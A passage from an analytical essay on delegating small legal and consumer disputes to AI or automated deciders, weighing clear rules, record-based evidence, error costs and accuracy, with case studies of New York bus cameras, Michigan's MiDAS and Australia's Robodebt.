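For most minor whiplash injuries from road accidents in England and Wales, regulations made in 2021 replaced the judge's valuation with a fixed tariff based mainly on how long the injury lasts. A program can read the tariff reliably. But claimants often have other injuries too, such as a damaged knee. In *Hassam v Rabot* (2024), the UK Supreme Court told judges to add the tariff amount to the ordinary award for the other injury, then consider reducing the total for any overlap. Deciding on that reduction requires judgment.

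Vos's proposal therefore works best if only part of the assessment is delegated to a machine. The machine could calculate the award once the parties agree on the injury and its effects, or once a judge has made findings. It could also show both sides the range of past awards, which might help them settle. These uses don't show that the whole assessment is mechanical. Vos offers no test results for that stronger claim, and he attaches conditions to any machine decision, including fully informed consent.

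### Can language models handle standards?

One objection is that this describes older software. A hand-written program cannot apply "reasonable", but a language model can read the tenant's complaint, compare it with earlier decisions and explain why £300 is or is not reasonable redress. Human judges disagree about standards too, and we still let them decide such cases. On this view, there is no need to insist on a rule if a model's answers fall within the range of what competent judges would decide.

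The objection is right about what the technology can produce, so standards should not be excluded on the ground that a machine cannot produce an answer when asked to apply them. How well models apply rules and standards has to be tested by experiment, and a later section discusses those experiments.

However, a fluent explanation does not show that the result is right. If the landlord left the damp for five months, a model could write that £300 is fair because the landlord apologised and the tenant missed two appointments, or that £300 is too little because a child slept in the room. Both explanations might be well organised and faithful to the file, and a reader could not tell from the prose which outcome an experienced ombudsman would choose. A written explanation also does not prove that the stated reasons produced the outcome. By contrast, if the model gives a passenger €600 for a flight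 of 1,200 km, the error is plain however good the writing is.

Judges' reasons have the same limitation, up to a point, because a judge can also reach a result first and justify it afterwards. The main difference is that a judge is answerable for the decision and an appeal court can substitute its own view. A machine that decides thousands of cases with few appeals lacks much of that protection. A slight bias towards landlords could affect all of those cases without making any single decision look wrong.

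The argument against delegating standards to a machine is that an institution may lack evidence that the machine applies them reliably. To get that evidence, it would need a set of past disputes that several qualified people had decided independently, and it would need to know how often they agreed. If they nearly always agree, the standard works much like a rule for that category of dispute, and the institution can test the machine against their answers. If they agree only two times in three, even an excellent machine will look unreliable, and a poor one will be hard to detect.

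Where a real rule exists, ordinary code is often a better tool than a language model for applying it. In a claim for a delayed flight, for example, the model can pull the flight number and arrival time out of an untidy letter, and a few lines of code can then calculate the compensation the same way every time.

### When the cases stop coming

Automation can also stop the law from developing, as *Sturgeon* illustrates. If an authority had automated claims for delayed flights in 2008 using the text of the 2004 regulation, its program would have refused compensation for every delay, and a test against that text would have found no errors. Passengers can get compensation for long delays today because some of them contested such refusals and national judges referred their cases to the Court of Justice.

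Much of the rest of this law developed in the same way. Mondaq lists five other judgments that the 2026 reform writes into legislation, on matters from missed connections to the meaning of "flight". Legislators took 17 years to put the result of *Sturgeon* into the regulation. If machines had decided such claims instead of courts, passengers might have waited at least that long for any change.

Vos raises a version of this worry himself. He argues that a machine's decision reflects the state of knowledge at one moment, and that people may struggle to shape the law if they lose the ability to check what machines decide. Injury damages could become circular, because the guidelines draw on awards that judges have made. If a machine made the awards by following the guidelines, the next edition would draw mostly on awards derived from the last one.

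The law may also change to suit the machine, as the American legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman argue in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019). They contrast "equitable justice", which relies on discretion and moral judgment in the individual case, with "codified justice", which favours standardised outcomes. Because AI adjudication is cheap and looks impartial, they expect it to encourage a shift towards codified justice, which would in turn favour the use of AI. Lawmakers who want automation would have a reason to replace "reasonable redress" with a list of fixed sums, whether or not this left tenants better off.

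The flight reform contains a small change of this type, though its drafters may simply have wanted certainty. In a 2014 case against Germanwings, the Court of Justice held that a flight arrives when a door opens, because passengers cannot go about their business while shut inside. Under the joint text, a flight arrives when the aircraft reaches its stand and the parking brakes engage. A system can read that moment from a log more easily, but the new definition leaves out the minutes passengers spend waiting for the door, which can decide whether a delay passes three hours.

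Codification has benefits. A passenger who can look up the amount owed doesn't need a lawyer, and a landlord who knows the deadline can plan for it. The risk is dropping a distinction that people care about because the rule is easier to automate without it.

Re and Solow-Niederman consider dividing the work between human and AI adjudicators, but warn that this has its own problems. One is that somebody must recognise when a case ought to change the law, and such a case may look like an ordinary losing claim. The amount at stake is little help in identifying one. In *Sturgeon*, for example, the regulation entitled each passenger to €600 at most.

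## What evidence can be judged without hearing people?

Even a clear rule gives the wrong result when the facts are wrong. A program can apply the compensation rule for delayed flights correctly and still refuse a valid claim because somebody logged the wrong arrival time. The second criterion for delegation is therefore that records are enough to establish the facts. Both sides should be able to see those records, and a third party should have made them or be able to verify them.

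A record can easily seem more independent than it is. In the case of the missing headphones, the buyer says the driver never handed over the parcel, and that same driver made the delivery scan. The scan is therefore one side's account of the handover, even though the carrier has no part in the sale. A photograph of the doorstep would help to verify it, provided the buyer can also see the photograph and say if it shows the wrong door.

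### From logs to witnesses

The table orders evidence from the easiest for a machine to judge to the hardest.

| Evidence | Example | What the decider has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| System logs | A delivery scan or payment record | Whether the log is complete and describes the right event |
| Documents | A receipt or vehicle licence | Whether it is genuine and covers the right person and date |
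| Photographs | A cracked earpiece or a patch of damp | When and where someone took it, and what lies outside the frame |
| Conflicting written accounts | The tenant says she reported the damp in May, the landlord says July | Which account fits the rest of the file |
| Witnesses of disputed credibility | The buyer and the driver describe what happened at the door | Whom to believe when nothing else can settle it |

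The order reflects how much the decider has to infer, not how often the evidence is true.

Institutions start with documents-only cases because the parties have already put everything in a form that software can read, and nobody has to question a witness. These cases can still depend on credibility, because parties who present their case only in documents can disagree in them about what happened. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) is therefore too optimistic when it argues that the American Arbitration Association's documents-only limit on its AI Arbitrator removes every case that depends on testimony or credibility.

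An appeal at the Traffic Penalty Tribunal shows how much whoever decides a case may still have to infer. A driver in Rotherham had stopped in a restricted bay when a warning light came on. Her father wrote that her key fob battery had failed and that he had driven over with a new one. The adjudicator would have expected her to wait by the car, since her father was only minutes away. That expectation comes from knowing how people usually behave, which no log or receipt could show.

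Skipping the hearing also does not necessarily save human deciders time. The Road User Charging Adjudicators' *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), which covers appeals over London's congestion and emissions charges, gives an average of 12.6 minutes for a case decided on the papers and 11.5 minutes for one with a hearing.

### Can people tell who is lying?

Most people can barely tell whether someone is lying by watching them, although a common argument for hearings is that judges can do this with witnesses. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who had tried to distinguish lies from truths without special training or aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

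Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 100 witnesses are lying. At those rates, an observer would disbelieve about nine of the liars and 31 of the honest witnesses, so more than three in four of the people disbelieved would be telling the truth.

Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that experienced observers did no better than inexperienced ones, and that the best individual score, about 75%, was no higher than luck would produce among so many people.

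*Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) concludes that decades of work have found no reliable non-verbal sign of lying. The meta-analysis *Why do lie-catchers fail?* attributes poor lie detection more to the small differences between how liars and honest people behave than to people looking for the wrong things. Watching for nervousness can also mislead observers. In an experiment described in *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior*, observers who did so were right only 39.2% of the time, because the smugglers seemed calmer than the innocent people.

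What people say is more useful than their demeanour for detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo found that people judge lies they can hear better than lies they can only see. *I Told You So!* reports that liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more often, and a reader can look for both in a written statement. Skipping a hearing therefore loses little useful evidence from demeanour. The bigger loss is the chance to ask a follow-up question when an answer is vague.

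The 54% figure doesn't measure how often courts make mistakes, because judges can also compare testimony with the file and hear cross-examination. Poor human performance also doesn't show that a language model would do better from the text alone. In 2025–26, London motorists disputing a road charge won 44% of cases that had a hearing and 37% of those decided on written evidence alone, but people with stronger cases may be more likely to ask for a hearing.

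### What the camera leaves out

In appeals against London's road charges, Transport for London must first produce evidence that a vehicle covered by the scheme was in the zone during charging hours, that the appellant is its registered keeper, and that the correct payment never arrived. Cameras, a vehicle register and a payment log can establish all of this. The motorist must then show that one of six statutory grounds probably applies, for example that he had already sold the car or that somebody took it without his consent. A picture of the car in the zone does not help prove either.

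A picture of a parked car looks the same whether the driver went shopping or stopped because a passenger had collapsed. The council decides whether to be lenient, but it sometimes sees the medical evidence only once the driver appeals. London's parking adjudicators can refuse an appeal but send it back with a recommendation that the council consider compelling reasons for cancelling the penalty. The Environment and Traffic Adjudicators' *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025) records 237 of these recommendations. A system that could only allow or refuse appeals could not make them.

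Signs and markings cause a different problem, because the decider may not realise that they matter. A motorist in Scotland received a penalty in 2022 for parking without a permit or ticket on display, and sent photographs that he said showed worn bay markings. The first tribunal disregarded them as irrelevant to whether he had displayed a ticket. Scottish Legal News' *Upper Tribunal rules parking tribunal was wrong not to consider evidence* reports that a higher tribunal found the photographs should have been considered. Software that checked only for a valid ticket would make the same mistake every time.

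When a number plate has been cloned, the camera reads it correctly but the council traces the wrong car. Often the owner's only evidence is the reference number of a report to the police or to Action Fraud, the national fraud reporting service. The Environment and Traffic Adjudicators say that neither they nor the councils can open those reports, so nobody involved in the appeal can use this independent record.

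### New York's bus-lane tickets

In those examples the camera record is incomplete or points to the wrong person, but in New York the camera system misclassified what it had filmed. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) mounts AI cameras on buses to catch vehicles that block bus lanes. MTA guidance lets drivers stop quickly to pick up or drop off passengers, so a single picture is weak evidence of a violation. According to the MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement Fines Begin Friday, Jan. 9*, cameras on more than one bus capture each violation, and the file includes video, images, the plate, the location and the time.

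NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations* reports that, despite these detailed records, the system wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles on two routes. The software did not recognise legal parking spaces that interrupt the bus lane, so it ticketed more than 870 vehicles parked in them. Most of the rest received fines during a 60-day warning period, when no one should have had to pay.

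The mistakes came from a faulty map of the kerb and the wrong start date for fines. Nothing suggests that the cameras misread the plates or the times. One driver's ticket even included a photograph of his car outside the bus lane. The city says a person reviews every ticket from its automated cameras, but it would not explain how the reviewers missed these mistakes.

Appeals did not correct the errors quickly either. OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers who block* (2025) describes a driver who tried to contest his tickets in court, made little progress, and received apologies only after a television station covered the story. The MTA has since cancelled the mistaken tickets and refunded payments.

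Bus cameras had issued more than 530,000 tickets since 2019, so the known errors amount to about 0.7% of them. But someone who regularly parks in one of the unmapped spaces can be wrongly ticketed many times. The driver in the OPB story collected about ten tickets. An AI system that used the same kerb map to decide his appeals would have upheld every ticket. To find the mistake, it would have needed a source that the ticketing software had not used, such as the street signs.

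### How often motorists win

Four British appeal schemes publish enough figures to separate appeals that the authority or parking company contested from those it did not. The percentages below come from those figures and treat withdrawn appeals as losses. The figures for private car parks come from POPLA, that sector's appeals service, as reported in This Is The Coast's *Key parking fine rules clarified by appeals body*.

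| Appeals | Won by motorists | Won when contested |
|---|---|---|
| Council parking, Wales and England outside London, 2025–26 | 40% | 22% |
| Council parking, London, 2024–25 | 49% | 29% |
| Road charges, London, 2025–26 | 38% | 12% |
| Private parking, year to October 2025 | 50% | 22% |

In every scheme, most of the motorists' wins were uncontested, so their overall success rate is a poor guide to how often an adjudicator examined the evidence and overturned the ticket. London's councils often give no reason for dropping a case, so an outsider cannot tell whether the original record was wrong or the motorist had produced a new document.

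In London, motorists' success rate in parking appeals had been 55% a year earlier. London Councils, which represents the boroughs, attributed the fall to better evidence from the boroughs, The Independent reports. The tribunal's counts are consistent with that explanation, because the share of uncontested appeals stayed at 29% while motorists' success rate in contested ones fell from 37% to 29%. But a rise in weak appeals would have had the same effect.

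These rates don't measure how many tickets are wrong, because few people appeal. Only 0.64% of private parking charges reached the appeals service, according to POPLA's *Over 100,000 Motorists Appeal Private Parking Charges* (2026).

The Road User Charging Adjudicators also publish results by ground. Motorists who denied being the registered keeper won 1,330 of 1,809 appeals, or 74%. Those who said they had already paid won 28%, and those who said someone had used the vehicle without their consent won 45%. The most common argument, that no charge was due under the scheme, succeeded in 37% of cases.

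The keeper cases look the most suitable for software because a dated proof of sale can often settle them. They also show the danger of treating the official register as conclusive. Payment disputes are less simple than they look, because many of these motorists tried to pay but entered the wrong date or number plate. For private car parks, POPLA expects operators to notice simple errors, such as the letter O typed instead of a zero, and cancel the charge. A program can search the payment log for near matches, but only if someone has included that step.

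### Facts that nobody supplies

One side usually holds most of the records. The landlord has the repair log, the carrier has the scanner data, and the tenant or buyer may have a few photographs. In an appeal from the Vale of Glamorgan, a company said its vehicle had broken down and only the council could obtain the CCTV footage. The council replied that its CCTV was for public protection, not parking. The adjudicator decided that the footage would not have changed the result, because the company could have returned to the vehicle sooner. The company has applied for judicial review. In a case where the footage did matter, a system that judged only what the parties uploaded would favour the side that withheld it.

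People without lawyers also leave out evidence they could supply. A private hire driver in Nottingham appealed against a penalty for using a bus lane that licensed private hire vehicles could enter at that hour. He sent his driver's licence, a job sheet and photographs of licence plates on the car. One plate had expired before the journey, and the photograph of the other had no date. He needed to send the vehicle's own licence, showing that it was valid on the day, but he never did, and he lost the appeal.

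Chatbots do not necessarily fill such gaps, because they can add legal argument when the adjudicator needs a fact, such as the date the driver sold the car. London's adjudicators now receive long, legalistic submissions with irrelevant case law, and five of the seven cases cited in one parking appeal did not exist. POPLA says many AI-written appeals are too general and that motorists do better with specific, personal grounds.

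A passive system decides on the evidence it receives, while an active one would check the file against each fact the rule requires and ask whoever is likely to know about anything missing. For example, many motorists argue that they were not driving. This is no defence to a London road charge, because the registered keeper is liable, so a passive system would correctly refuse the appeal. An active system would first ask who had the car and how they came to have it, and might learn that it had been stolen.

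The system should start with an open question and then ask for proof, such as a crime report, because a question like "Did someone take the car without your consent?" suggests to the motorist what to claim. It should also question the other side. If a landlord refuses to produce its repair log, the rules can allow the decider to hold the refusal against the landlord.

Asking for a document does not always work. Nottingham's council had already requested the vehicle licence through the tribunal's messaging system. A clearer request might have helped if it had explained that the driver's own licence was not enough and given the date the document had to cover. He may also have had no valid licence to send.

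### Fabricated photographs and receipts

Asking for more evidence gives dishonest people another chance to invent it. Online sellers often refund cheap or perishable goods based on a photograph, because return shipping and inspection would cost more than the goods. Practical Ecommerce warns that AI-generated pictures of damage can pass online checks, especially automated ones. In a case from Dataconomy's *Retailers struggle to spot AI doctored images in refund requests* (2025), a seller noticed that the crabs in a buyer's video had the wrong number of legs and changed sex between clips. Police confirmed that the video was AI-generated, and they detained the buyer.

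Buyers in several countries have reportedly used AI-generated images to fake damage and get refunds without returning the goods. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used for E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2025) describes cases in China, and its *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes cases on Vinted, Amazon and Fnac. Insurance and expense claims are vulnerable to similar fraud. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) notes that insurers pay claims based on submitted pictures of damaged cars and homes, and that employers reimburse expenses based on pictures of receipts.

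It is uncertain how common fake refund claims are. The most specific statements come from Forter, a company that sells fraud prevention. Its chief executive said in 2025 that doctored refund claims had risen by more than 15% since the start of the year. By June 2026 the company was calling AI-generated damage claims the fastest-growing form of return abuse, according to Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (2026). Neither statement gives the share of refund claims that are fake.

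Some merchants have responded with AI tools that look for doctored images. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities have also launched detection tools. Dataconomy describes the technology as imperfect and says that retailers are considering stricter return policies, which would inconvenience honest customers.

Evidence is safer to rely on when the claimant could not easily have made it. A seller can ask for damaged £40 headphones back before refunding the buyer, though that makes less sense for a box of crabs. A marketplace can check a receipt against its own payment record instead of studying the picture. Written submissions need the same caution, since a party may word one to sway the model that reads it. A buyer's statement that the parcel never came is still only a claim, even if it is worded confidently.

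A document can look suspicious without being forged. In a traffic appeal reported by Local Government Lawyer, the only explanations either side offered for a set of disputed documents were fraud and a fault in the council's printing system. The adjudicator noted that a finding of fraud would have extreme consequences for the motorist's representative, who was also a local councillor. Software could detect that the documents did not match, but a person should decide whether anyone had forged them.

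## How much harm can a wrong decision do?

Clear rules and good records reduce mistakes, but people and machines will still make some. The third criterion for delegation is how much harm those mistakes do. A marketplace can accept a fairly high error rate in disputes over £40 headphones if a more careful process costs £80 a case, but a court can't accept that rate when deciding whether a family keeps its home.

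### Mathews v. Eldridge

American constitutional law has a well-known test for this trade-off. In 1972 officials stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing a questionnaire and medical reports. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. In the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action affects
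2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of further safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the money and work that further safeguards would take

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court thought a hearing before disability benefits were cut off would add little, because disability decisions rest mostly on doctors' written reports. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments. Welfare decisions depend more on whether the recipient is believable, and losing the money may leave someone with nothing to live on.

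The two sides disagreed about how often officials were wrong. Hearings reversed 58.6% of the decisions that people appealed that far, but only 3.3% of all decisions.

*Mathews* binds governments, not private marketplaces, and sets only the minimum procedure that governments owe people. Its three factors are still a good starting point for any institution choosing between a person and a machine to decide disputes.

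### Turning the factors into a sum

For a whole category of disputes, the factors fit into a short formula:

cost per dispute = error rate × loss per error + handling cost

The loss per error represents the private interest. The handling cost is the public cost, or the company's cost if a marketplace runs the process. An institution values a safeguard, such as having a person decide, by comparing the error rates with and without it.

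Suppose, for illustration, that a person errs in 5% of cases and costs £80 a case, while a machine errs in 8% and costs £2. The totals then depend on how much the average mistake costs the person who suffers it:

| Average loss per error | Cost per dispute, person | Cost per dispute, machine |
|---|---|---|
| £40 | £82 | £5.20 |
| £1,000 | £130 | £82 |
| £2,600 | £210 | £210 |
| £10,000 | £580 | £802 |

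The two cost the same when the average loss from a wrong decision is (80 − 2) / (0.08 − 0.05) = £2,600. Below that, the machine is cheaper even though it makes more mistakes.

Small changes in accuracy move the break-even point a lot. It rises to £7,800 if the machine errs in 6% of cases and falls to £780 if the machine errs in 15%. An institution that hasn't measured both error rates therefore doesn't know its own limit.

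The formula also adds together costs that fall on different people. Over 1,000 disputes with £1,000 at stake in each, the machine saves the institution £78,000 and makes 30 extra mistakes, which cost the losing parties £30,000. The total cost is lower, but those 30 people get none of the savings unless someone compensates them.

### Waiting, and never claiming at all

The calculation should also include the cost of delay. Suppose a damp flat adds £50 a month to a tenant's heating bill, and a person takes six months longer than the machine to decide her complaint (these figures are also illustrative). That adds £300 to the cost of the human route and raises the break-even point from £2,600 to £12,600. However, a landlord who would rather not pay for the repair may be happy with a slow process.

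Some people with good claims never bring them. Imagine 100 buyers who are each owed £60. If a human process is slow, perhaps 20 of them claim, and at a 5% error rate 19 get their money. If an AI process takes five minutes, perhaps 70 claim, and at an 8% error rate about 64 get their money. About 45 more buyers are repaid under the AI process, even though it is less accurate.

That comparison leaves out the sellers. An easy process attracts bad claims as well as good ones, and honest sellers will lose some of the bad ones. Institutions also rarely know how many people give up on good claims.

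### What a £60 complaint can hide

Institutions often define a small dispute by the sum claimed, because anyone can check it, but that sum can be a very poor guide to the harm a wrong decision would do. A tenant might claim £60 because a contractor twice failed to come and inspect damp in her home. If the system wrongly rejects her complaint and everyone treats the matter as closed, she loses the £60 and still has the damp.

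Awaab Ishak died in 2020, aged two, of a severe respiratory condition after prolonged exposure to mould in his home, according to the government's page *Awaab’s Law in the social rented sector*. His father had first reported the mould in 2017. That report would have looked like thousands of others, and the landlord told him to paint over the mould.

Awaab's Law is coming into force in England in stages. The first stage, in force since October 2025, requires social landlords to both investigate emergencies and complete the safety work within 24 hours, according to *Awaab’s Law guidance for social landlords*. It also covers significant damp and mould, which landlords have ten working days to investigate and five working days to make safe, according to *Awaab’s Law guidance for tenants in social housing*.

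The second stage starts on 30 November 2026 and, according to the Law Society, adds seven types of hazard: electrical faults, falls, fire and explosion, excess cold, excess heat, structural collapse, and hygiene problems such as pests. *Safer social homes with stronger Awaab's Law protections* (2026), an explainer from the housing ministry (MHCLG), makes clear that this will bring in routine complaints such as a broken boiler. More hazards should follow in 2027.

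The danger also depends on who lives in the flat. Shelter's *How Awaab's law changes the rules on hazards in social housing* explains that a hazard can become an emergency because the occupier is, for example, a young child or pregnant. Two tenants could send in identical photographs of mould when only one of them might need help within a day, and a system can't distinguish the two cases without information about the household.

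Suppose that in 5% of £60 disputes, a wrong decision causes a hidden harm of £50,000 (an illustrative figure). The average loss per error is then 0.95 × £60 + 0.05 × £50,000 = £2,557. With the error rates used earlier, a dispute costs about £208 if a person decides it and £207 if the machine does. When only the £60 was at stake, the machine was £76 cheaper.

Even that result probably makes the machine look better than it is, because it assumes that mistakes are no more common in dangerous cases than in harmless ones. A machine may be more likely to misjudge a dangerous case that looks routine. If it gets 20% of the dangerous cases wrong but its overall error rate stays at 8%, its cost per dispute rises to about £506. People miss hidden dangers too, so a fair comparison needs error rates for both the machine and people on the dangerous cases alone. Passing such cases to a person helps only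 if the system recognises them.

### One fault in thousands of cases

If 100 adjudicators decide 10,000 cases and each independently gets 8% wrong, about 800 people get a wrong decision, scattered across all sorts of cases. Suppose instead that a program has an 8% chance of containing a fault that makes every one of its decisions wrong. On average that also comes to 800 mistakes, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000 because the errors are correlated. The cost formula gives the same result for both because it uses only the average.

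Real faults are usually narrower and affect everyone who shares some feature. For example, New York's bus cameras had the wrong map for some parking spaces, which affected everyone who parked there. A group of people can also make the same error, such as when a manager gives a whole office a bad instruction. But an office makes decisions more slowly than an AI, and someone in it may object.

Governments in Michigan and Australia both made a correlated error by averaging people's incomes.

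### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013, at a cost of $52 million. FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, the text of a 2023 appeal judgment, describes software built on logic trees, which are chains of fixed conditions. Together with an account by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it gives this sequence:

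1. The software compared the wages an employer reported for a three-month quarter with the weeks in which the worker had received benefits.
2. If the employer had not broken the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks.
3. If this put wages into a week when the worker was on benefits, the software flagged possible fraud and sent a questionnaire.
4. If the worker didn't reply, or ticked certain answers, the software made a finding of fraud.
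5. If the worker didn't protest within 30 days, the finding became final, with repayment and penalties to follow.

A worker might have earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. The software would have spread her $6,500 in earnings evenly over all 13 weeks, recording $500 for each, so she would have seemed to be working while she claimed benefits. The error affected people with interrupted work, whom unemployment benefits are meant to help, but not people who worked steadily all quarter and claimed nothing.

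The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes the full review, which covered cases involving 49,910 people. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that its computer system had made alone, and 44% of another 22,589 that the system had started and then passed to an investigator. Many accounts give the system an error rate of 93%, a figure from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

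In most of the reversals, the worker had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. MiDAS's error in these cases was the fraud accusation, which carried the heavy penalties. The 85% is a share of fraud findings, not of all the claims MiDAS handled, so using it in the formula as the system's general error rate would be a mistake.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's mid-review update, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), shows how many wrong findings one shortcut produced. By then, the agency had overturned 6,872 findings in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of those, or nearly 5,000, it had originally averaged quarterly wages.

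In principle, workers could ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, a commission and the state courts. Partly because these appeals were available, the appeal court in *Cahoo* found in favour of two agency supervisors whom four claimants had sued, without deciding whether the claimants' notices were constitutional. Yet appeals had resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases, about 7% of the total. The rest stood until the agency reviewed them.

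By 2017 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, but refunds could not undo some of the harm. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes people who lost their homes to foreclosure, went bankrupt and were still failing credit checks years later. In January 2024 a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of less than $7,000 each before legal fees. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state had admitted failing to have a person check the computer's conclusions.

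### Australia's Robodebt

The Australian debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran in various forms until late 2019. The benefits agency, now called Services Australia, compared the income people reported while on benefits with figures from the tax office. Where it found an unexplained difference, it calculated some debts by averaging the tax office figure. A student who worked full-time over the summer and claimed benefits during term would seem to have hidden a steady wage all year.

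Peter Whiteford, a professor who later analysed the Robodebt scheme for a public inquiry, spotted the problem in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or just under A$2,000 each on average. It admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated by averaging people's income. All of those debts were unlawful, so no sample is needed to estimate their error rate. Some of the people may have been overpaid, but averaging couldn't prove it.

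Compensation has come slowly, in two rounds. The first settlement, in 2021, was worth A$112 million. Williams, McEwan and Carter (2021) note in *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* that almost a third of its 648,000 group members were offered nothing. Evidence from the inquiry then led lawyers to reopen the case, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it.

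The robodebt settlement terms suggest how much harm a debt of A$2,000 could do. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) offers up to A$50,000 for physical or psychiatric injury and lets bereaved people claim if a debt materially contributed to a death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, 13 years after the robodebt pilot.

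### What carries over to disputes

Both systems made initial administrative decisions, not rulings between two parties, and both applied fixed rules that people had written. In each case the government was both accuser and judge. Their error rates are almost no help in estimating how often a language model would misjudge a claim for missing headphones. A two-sided dispute also has a protection that these systems lacked, because the other party has a reason to point out any mistakes it can see.

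A fault in a language model can also spread across many cases, as it did with MiDAS. The model's faults will probably be less uniform than MiDAS's, but everyone's case still goes through the same model. If it gave slightly less weight to complaints in poor English, tenants who had recently arrived in the country would lose more often, even if the overall error rate looked fine. An institution needs to check which groups the mistakes affect as well as how many there are.

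MiDAS also made findings of fraud when people didn't answer a questionnaire, and an automated payment order would carry the same risk of penalising debtors who don't reply because they are ill or have moved house.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review and a plain explanation of how the process works. It also wanted the government to open its business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and to consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decision systems. Most of these recommendations apply equally well to language models, although publishing the rules would achieve less.

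### Mistakes that nobody can undo

If a marketplace wrongly refuses a £40 refund, it can pay the money a month later with an apology, but if a court wrongly evicts a tenant, another family may be living in the flat by the time a later ruling goes in her favour. The loss per error in the formula should therefore mean the loss that remains after any correction, plus the harm done while waiting for it.

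Reversibility mattered in *Mathews* as well. The encyclopedia article "Mathews v. Eldridge" notes that a claimant who won a later hearing received full back payment. On that view, a wrong decision only delayed the money. Justice Brennan, dissenting, answered with harms that repayment would not undo. After Eldridge's benefits stopped, he lost his home to foreclosure and creditors took the family's furniture, so he, his wife and their children slept in one bed.

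The harm from a reversible decision also depends on how many people actually get it reversed. If half of the people wrongly refused £1,000 ask for a review and get their money, the average loss is £500, plus any harm from the wait. If only 7% do, roughly the share of MiDAS fraud cases that went through appeals, the average loss is £930, plus the same harm from waiting.

Institutions have some control over how much harm a wrong decision does. The Royal Commission recommended that officials generally not start or continue collecting a debt while the person is disputing it. A tribunal can also delay a penalty until the time for review has passed. Canada's rules for automated government decisions grade each decision partly by how reversible its effects are.

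Sometimes only one kind of mistake is dangerous. If a system wrongly orders an inspection of a wall that is dry, the landlord wastes a surveyor's fee. If it wrongly closes a complaint about mould, a child may keep breathing in spores. So a housing body could let the system order inspections by itself but require a person to close complaints.

### Should anyone put a price on rights?

Many people will find this exercise distasteful because, at a saving of £78 a case, it treats about 641 cheaper decisions as offsetting one injury of £50,000, and the injured person never agreed to the exchange. Soon after *Mathews*, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected more broadly in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus* (1976) that the Court's test was too concerned with accuracy and cost, and neglected values such as dignity and equality. A hearing may matter even to someone who loses it, because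 an official had to listen and answer.

The objection is a good reason not to let the formula decide everything, but the costs exist whether or not anyone counts them. If claimants have to pay for a careful human process, those with small claims go without. If the public pays, the money and the judge's time come from other cases, which then take longer. *Mathews* describes the basic requirement as a chance to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", and a tenant who waits a year for a ruling on damp has not been heard at a meaningful time.

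This reply shows that we should compare a machine with the process people really get, including its queues and fees, instead of with an ideal hearing that few can afford. But it doesn't show that the machine is the best remedy for the queue, since hiring more caseworkers or simplifying the forms might do more good. It also has little force where people already get a prompt hearing before they lose something that can't be restored. An institution can reasonably rule out evictions from the start, whatever the average, and use the formula to choose among the remaining disputes.

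## How accurate are the models, and how would anyone show it?

The fourth criterion for delegation is measured accuracy. The formula for the cost of a dispute requires an error rate, and measuring that rate requires first deciding what counts as an error. Language models do very well on some legal tests and badly on others, partly because the testers have defined accuracy differently.

### Accurate compared with what?

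Some disputes have an answer that anyone can check. For example, an airline that brings a passenger from Frankfurt to Athens more than three hours late owes €400 unless it has a defence. A model that awards €250 is wrong, even if a judge has mistakenly awarded the same amount in such a case.

In other disputes, the tester has to get the answers from people. The cheapest method is to give the model past disputes and count how often it reaches the recorded outcome. This treats every past decision as correct, so a model that repeats an adjudicator's mistake scores higher than one that avoids it.

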